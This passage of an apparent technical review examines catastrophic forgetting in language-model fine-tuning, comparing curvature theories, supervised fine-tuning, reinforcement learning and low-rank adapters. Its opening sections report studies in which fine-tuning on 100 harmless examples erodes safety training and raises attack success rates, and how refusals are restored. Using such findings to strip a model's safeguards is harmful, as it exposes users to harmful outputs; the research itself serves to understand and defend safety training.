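They also calculated ΔᵀFΔ, which they call the *overlap score*, from the weight changes of finished training runs. This is twice the rise in refusal loss that the expansion predicts. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. When they trained all the parameters, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the others, but with LoRAs it had no clear relationship to the damage. The score requires the fine-tuned weights, so it can help explain damage but can't predict it before training.

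The damage was also not universal. After Llama was trained with a LoRA on 100 mathematics problems, its score on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5 went from 1.11 to 1.10. Training on the same problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.63. Under the theory, stronger coupling in Qwen could explain this difference, but the researchers did not measure γ in either model.

They also did not measure how the damage grew over time, so the t⁴ law is untested. They say calculating the necessary curvature takes too much computation. Computing the full Hessian certainly does, but the law needs only the product Kn, which one can approximate from the difference between the gradients at two nearby points. Recording the refusal loss over the first few updates would be an even simpler test, since it would show whether doubling the time multiplies the damage by about 4 or about 16.

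### Damage without the most conflicting examples

Earlier studies attributed the loss of safety training to a small number of harmless-looking examples whose gradients conflict with that training. Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking Alpaca examples with two methods from those studies and fine-tuning on the 100 that conflicted least. They fine-tuned the standard Llama-3.1-8B and two versions with extra safety training. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

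| Version | Before | 100 random examples | Least conflicting, first method | Least conflicting, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Choosing the least conflicting examples reduced the damage in five of the six comparisons but never came close to preventing it. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict is sufficient to break safety training but not necessary. The evidence that it is sufficient comes mainly from the earlier studies, because their paper gives no figures for the most conflicting examples.

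"Conflict" also has an unusual meaning here, because the first method measures how closely an example's gradient resembles the gradient from harmful training data. An example can score low on this measure and still raise the loss on refusals. Ranking examples before training also misses any conflict that develops later, such as the conflict in the two-parameter example above. Harm without gradient conflict is plausible given the experiments on erasing fine-tuned behaviour in Pythia-70M, but this test doesn't establish that it occurs.

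### Flattening, and a fragile last step

Guo and colleagues propose that safety training works mainly by *routing*. On this view, the model already recognises harmful requests, and safety training teaches its last layers to turn that recognition into a refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless data then disrupts this step.

The geometric evidence comes from the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for refusals, measured separately in each part of the network. Extra safety training lowered it roughly a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's feed-forward block. In a model trained on science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold in the same block.

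These changes may partly reflect how confident the model is. Guo and colleagues used the empirical Fisher, which is calculated using only the correct answer. For a simple choice between refusing and complying, this measure is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing. If safety training raises p from 0.9 to 0.99, this factor falls a hundredfold. If fine-tuning then lowers p to 0.967, the factor rises about elevenfold. The sharpening could therefore be a result of weaker refusals rather than their cause. But a change in confidence alone would not explain why the last layer sharpened while the middle layers flattened, so where the change occurred is better evidence for routing than how large it was.

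The researchers also copied internal activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one at the start of its answer. Copying the last layer's output restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. Nearly full recovery is expected here, because the model only rescales that output and converts it into token scores. The smaller recovery from copying earlier layers is more informative, because it suggests that much of the change happens late in the network.

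Refusals were also easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. In the version with the most safety training, starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights. As in Zheng and colleagues' experiments on invented biographies, the model still had much of what it seemed to have lost.

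### Whether the two Fisher studies measure the same thing

Max Springer and colleagues say that safety depends on a few sharp directions, while Guo and colleagues find that safety training makes the landscape flatter. They can both be right, because curvature can shrink overall and still be concentrated in a few directions. If the eigenvalues are 100, 1, 1 and 1, the largest makes up 97% of the total. Dividing all four by 100 makes the surface a hundred times flatter without changing that share.

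Max Springer and colleagues measured this shape at a single checkpoint of each model. Guo and colleagues tracked the size of the largest eigenvalue across checkpoints, but they measured the shape only before the extra safety training. At that point, the largest eigenvalues accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions. The team doesn't report whether the curvature was still this concentrated after the hundredfold flattening.

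Under the t⁴ law, safety training can still collapse rapidly from a flatter start. Reducing λ a hundredfold cuts the damage at any given time a hundredfold, but reaching the same level of damage takes only about 3.2 times as long (the fourth root of 100). However, the law treats λ as constant, and Guo and colleagues found that curvature in the last layer changed elevenfold during a short run. They did not measure γ, which depends on the fine-tuning loss, so their results don't test curvature coupling.

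Guo and colleagues tested the role of curvature more directly by changing it during fine-tuning. They repeated the fine-tuning with an adaptive form of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) on three versions each of Llama and Qwen. After 100 harmless examples, attack success rates were 8 to 54 percentage points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, they ranged from 23 points lower to 2 points higher. The SAM runs used smaller batches, and Guo and colleagues did not compare models at equal loss on the new data, so some of the early protection may have come from the models learning less from that data.

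## Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and low-rank adapters compared

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning at equal new-task performance and found that reinforcement learning forgot less.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can. For SFT, they trained the language model to imitate solutions from DeepSeek R1 in mathematics and GPT-4o in chemistry. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, which compares the reward for each response with the average for its group. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for moving away from the base model. They measured forgetting in the language model on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and code, and in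 the robot-control model on opening and closing drawers.

The team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between new-task and old-task scores. As new-task scores rose, old-task scores stayed nearly constant with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large drops on old ones. SFT on chemistry gave the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

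### Output divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far the model's outputs on the *new* task have moved from the base model's. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the base model gives output y the probability p(y) and the tuned model gives it q(y), the divergence is

KL = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

averaged over new-task prompts. It is zero if the two models agree and large if the tuned model has nearly ruled out outputs that the base model considered likely.

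To test the idea over many runs, the researchers used a small network trained on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing. In the digit task, any label of the right parity was correct, so an even digit could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured forgetting on clothing. Supervised fine-tuning used arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit, while reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity.

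The table shows how well a quadratic curve in each quantity predicted forgetting. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, base to tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, tuned to base | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Parameter distance, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Largest singular value of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Change in activations (L2) | 0.55 |
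| Parameter distance, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

The fit for KL divergence was weaker in the language models, at 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues report the rival predictors only for the small network, so the predictors could rank differently in language models.

An intervention supports the causal claim. The team calculated which of the many correct ways to label the digits was closest to the base model's own outputs, and used it for SFT. The resulting network forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on labels from a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

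Suppose the base model sees an even digit and gives 50% to the label 4, 20% to 0 and 30% to the odd labels together. An ideal reinforcement learner that reaches 99% accuracy scales up the probabilities of both correct labels in proportion, to about 71% for 4 and 28% for 0, and the KL divergence is 0.78. SFT with the label 0 might instead end with 98% on 0 and 1% on 4, which gives the same accuracy but a divergence of 2.66.

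Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward reaches the correct solution closest to the base model. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet these conditions. In the proof, "closest" means having the smallest divergence from the tuned model to the base model, but their best predictor of forgetting is the divergence from base to tuned.

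### Why new-task divergence can mislead

The divergence is at its minimum, zero, before the parameters move, so for a small displacement Δ it is approximately the ½ΔᵀFΔ introduced near the beginning. Here F is the Fisher matrix for the inputs used to measure the divergence. Those inputs come from the new task, so the predictor uses the new task's Fisher matrix, but damage to old behaviour depends on the old task's.

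Because these matrices differ, the move with the smaller divergence on the new task can have the larger divergence on the old one. Suppose the new task's Fisher matrix has the value 100 along x and 1 along y, and the old task's has 1 along x and 100 along y. A move of 0.1 along x gives a divergence of 0.5 on the new task and 0.005 on the old one. A move of 0.1 along y gives 0.005 on the new task and 0.5 on the old one.

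New-task divergence can still work well within one experiment. If several runs move in similar directions by different amounts, both divergences grow together and a single curve fits every run, though a different pair of tasks would need a different curve.

Measurements in *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) are consistent with this. When Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, the divergence was 3.0 and scores on other tasks fell by 14.0 points. After the same kind of training on instruction following, the divergence was 25.0, but scores on other tasks fell by only 3.0 points. Across two small models, three tasks and three training methods, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports a model that retained more after reinforcement learning than after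 SFT, even though its outputs diverged further after reinforcement learning.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that only divergence on old-task inputs has a guaranteed link to forgetting. They prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of H tokens, the average old-task reward can change by at most √(H × KL/2), where KL is the average divergence per token. For 1,000 tokens and a divergence of 0.001, this limit is 0.71, so the guarantee is loose for long answers.

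The Fisher-weighted distance in the table used old-task inputs, so it should approximate old-task divergence, but its R² was only 0.58. Perhaps the parameters moved too far for the approximation to hold, or perhaps the weighting ignored interactions between parameters, as elastic weight consolidation does. The weak fit is evidence against using a local Fisher calculation for a whole run, but it isn't evidence that old-task behaviour is unimportant.

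### The model's own outputs

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on responses that the model has just written (*on-policy* data) and can make wrong responses less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the chemistry task. A method that trained only on the model's own correct responses behaved like GRPO, while one that also learned from wrong responses, but took all its data from outside the model, behaved like SFT. The source of the data therefore mattered more than learning from wrong responses.

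Chen, Razin and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their SFT data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The table shows the gain on each new task and the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
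| Llama 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing GRPO's penalty for diverging from the initial model made little difference, except for Llama models on instruction following. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare responses within a group learned less but also forgot little.

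SFT on correct answers from the initial model still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers with the current model at the start of each pass through the data mostly prevented it. This forgetting is hard to reconcile with the theory in *RL's Razor*, because keeping only the initial model's correct answers gives samples from the distribution that the proof identifies as closest to that model. The model may have forgotten because it overfitted to the training set, which had at most five answers per prompt. If so, forgetting depends on both the target distribution and how training approaches it.

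Chen, Razin and colleagues illustrate reinforcement learning's advantage with a model whose outputs form two separate bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. SFT moved probability away from the old curve to cover the new target, losing 0.12 of the overlap with old behaviour, while reinforcement learning mostly shifted the new curve. The advantage disappeared with only one curve, where reinforcement learning lost slightly more overlap than SFT (0.70 against 0.64). Reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new target was far from anything the model already produced. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result, that the pressure on old behaviour becomes exponentially small as the two curves separate.

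### When SFT keeps up

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that on-policy data are necessary. They returned to the Llama 8B general-knowledge experiment, where SFT had caused the largest drop in the table above. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO's new-task score and caused essentially no forgetting. On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced new-task performance by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points of old performance.

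They then compared SFT with *self-distillation*, an on-policy method. The model writes an answer, and a slowly updated copy of the model that has also seen the correct solution supplies target probabilities for each token of that answer. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest sum of new-task gain and old-task change. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points.

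| New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | Self-distillation gain | Self-distillation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT was competitive on the first two tasks but not on the bar exam. With forgetting limited to 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points on the exam and self-distillation gained 18.5. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates, though high rates caused severe forgetting with both methods. On-policy data thus seem to widen the range of settings that work and, on some tasks, to improve the best available trade-off between learning and forgetting.

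Shenfeld and colleagues also tried several learning rates, but none below 10⁻⁵ for SFT on language models. Lin and colleagues' models kept most of their general abilities at a tenth of that rate, so the frontier in *RL's Razor* may understate what SFT can do.

Joshi and colleagues also looked for warning signs of forgetting that can be measured without old-task data. They tracked the new-task loss and three measures of parameter distance, and none noticeably distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others. This agrees with the poor fit for plain distance in the small network.

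Forgetting also depends on the source of the demonstrations. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on solutions from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model than in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose own outputs were presumably closer to those solutions. On-policy methods can have a similar problem. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows that a poorly matched teacher in self-distillation adds divergence even on the model's own answers. However, its conclusion about forgetting assumes that forgetting rises with divergence.

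### Reinforcement learning on many tasks in turn

Most of these experiments trained models on a single new task. *Beyond Forgetting* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on five sequences of four to ten reasoning tasks. Training on later tasks lowered scores on earlier ones by an average of only 2.47 percentage points.

In the longest sequence, Qwen3-4B learned ten text tasks, such as breaking ciphers, rotating matrices and measuring water with jugs. The mean cosine similarity between two tasks' gradients was 0.345, and 82.2% of task pairs had a positive cosine. This mean is far higher than the near-zero values other studies found between unrelated domains.

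Luo, Zhang and colleagues attribute the alignment to reasoning skills that the tasks share. Their example could also have a simpler explanation: the model learned to finish and give an answer, which would help on every task, whatever reasoning it requires. Before any training, the model found a correct solution to a jug puzzle but kept generating doubts about it and never gave an answer.

Alignment also explains only part of the result. Positive alignment alone predicts that earlier tasks improve, but on average they got slightly worse. The first-order effect on a task depends on the inner products between gradients, so a few long, conflicting gradients can outweigh many short, aligned ones. If four pairs of gradients each have lengths of 1 and a cosine of 0.5, and a fifth pair has lengths of 3 and a cosine of −0.5, the mean cosine is 0.3 but the mean inner product is −0.5. The researchers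 acknowledge that their analysis is local and doesn't capture how effects build up over a long training run.

Preventing forgetting was not enough to match joint training. Final scores averaged 88% of those from training on all tasks together, partly because the model learned each new task less well. Penalizing divergence from the previous model improved retention but reduced learning by almost as much.

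Replay worked better, but only when the current model wrote new responses to the old prompts. On the ten text tasks, the final score was 49.9% without replay, 47.5% with stored responses, and 63.3% with new responses, close to the 65.3% from joint training. This is further evidence for on-policy data, although most of the average gain across the five sequences came from better learning rather than less forgetting.

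Reinforcement learning caused much more forgetting in the experiments by Luo, Wang and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five dissimilar tasks one after another: medical questions, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. The table compares the average percentage score across tasks, measured just after the model learned each one, with the average at the end of the sequence.

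| Method | Just after learning | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GSPO, a related algorithm | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| GSPO with protected parameters | 69.7 | 67.3 |

GRPO lost 11 points, which is substantial, though about half as much as SFT lost. The tasks were less similar than those in *Beyond Forgetting*, which could have reduced gradient alignment, but Luo, Wang and colleagues did not measure gradient alignment.

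The last row shows their own method, which penalises changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks. They argue that these parameters tend to have high Fisher values. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen parameters gave a final score of only 56.2%, so the choice of parameters mattered, not just the limit on movement.

### Whether adapters forget less or only learn less

The question of equal learning also applies to low-rank adapters (LoRAs). *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared them with full fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters, on Llama-2-7B. The study trained the model on programming and mathematics, using either billions of tokens of raw text or at least about 100,000 question–answer pairs, and measured forgetting with three benchmarks of common sense and science.

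After 20 billion tokens of Python code, full fine-tuning scored 26.3% on programming and 54.5% on the old benchmarks, while a rank-256 LoRA scored 22.4% and 61.7%. The LoRA forgot less, but it learned only about as much as full fine-tuning did from 4 billion tokens.

Which method forgot less for the same amount of learning depended on the domain. When trained on programming questions and answers, the rank-256 LoRA scored 49.8%, matching full fine-tuning's best score of 49.7%, and forgot less. In mathematics, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off. When trained on raw mathematical text, it scored 29.3% on grade-school problems, compared with 20.3% for the best LoRA, and the two forgot almost the same amount. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA may be preferable for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

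They had used only the learning rate at which each method learned best. Liu and colleagues instead included every learning rate they tried, along with checkpoints from partway through training. On GPT-2, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, and higher-rank LoRAs generally had better trade-offs than lower-rank ones. When Liu and colleagues kept only the learning rate at which each method learned best, they reproduced the earlier pattern. These results suggest that full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate can provide much of LoRA's apparent protection against forgetting.

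Their test on Llama-2-7B covered only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning better. They tested code on the much smaller GPT-2, so LoRA's advantage on code at 7 billion parameters remains unexplained.

Yang and colleagues more directly compared how much models forget when they learn the same amount. On four sets of questions, a rank-16 LoRA and full fine-tuning taught Qwen2.5-1.5B almost exactly the same number of new answers. The LoRA model forgot 705 old answers in total, and the fully fine-tuned model forgot 703.

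Studies that don't match how much each method learns still often favour LoRA. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a BERT model that learned several language tasks in turn forgot 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But full fine-tuning had the higher final average accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5%, so its extra learning more than made up for its forgetting. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) found that, among methods that train few parameters, LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. It chose each method's learning rate by new-task performance alone, a practice that Liu and colleagues criticise.

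Some of LoRA's protection comes from the parts of the model it leaves frozen. In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), a LoRA at its best learning rate reduced forgetting by 12.0% in a Qwen model trained on Korean, but also reduced learning by 27.1%. Most of the benefit came from freezing the output head, the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. Unfreezing it raised forgetting from 0.121 to 2.820 nats. Low rank helped at the high learning rates typical of LoRA. At such a rate, TinyLlama forgot 5.13 nats with only the output head frozen, but only 0.062 nats with a LoRA.

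A higher adapter rank allows more forgetting but doesn't always improve learning. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified network in which transfer to the new task stops improving once the rank reaches the number of directions the task needs, while forgetting continues to grow as the rank increases.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty during LoRA training for changes in directions where the loss on the old domain curves sharply. Its most protective setting kept 65.9% accuracy on the old domain, compared with 60.9% for ordinary LoRA. The curvature-weighted penalty also gave a better trade-off between learning the new domain and retaining the old one than a penalty that treated all changes to the adapter equally.
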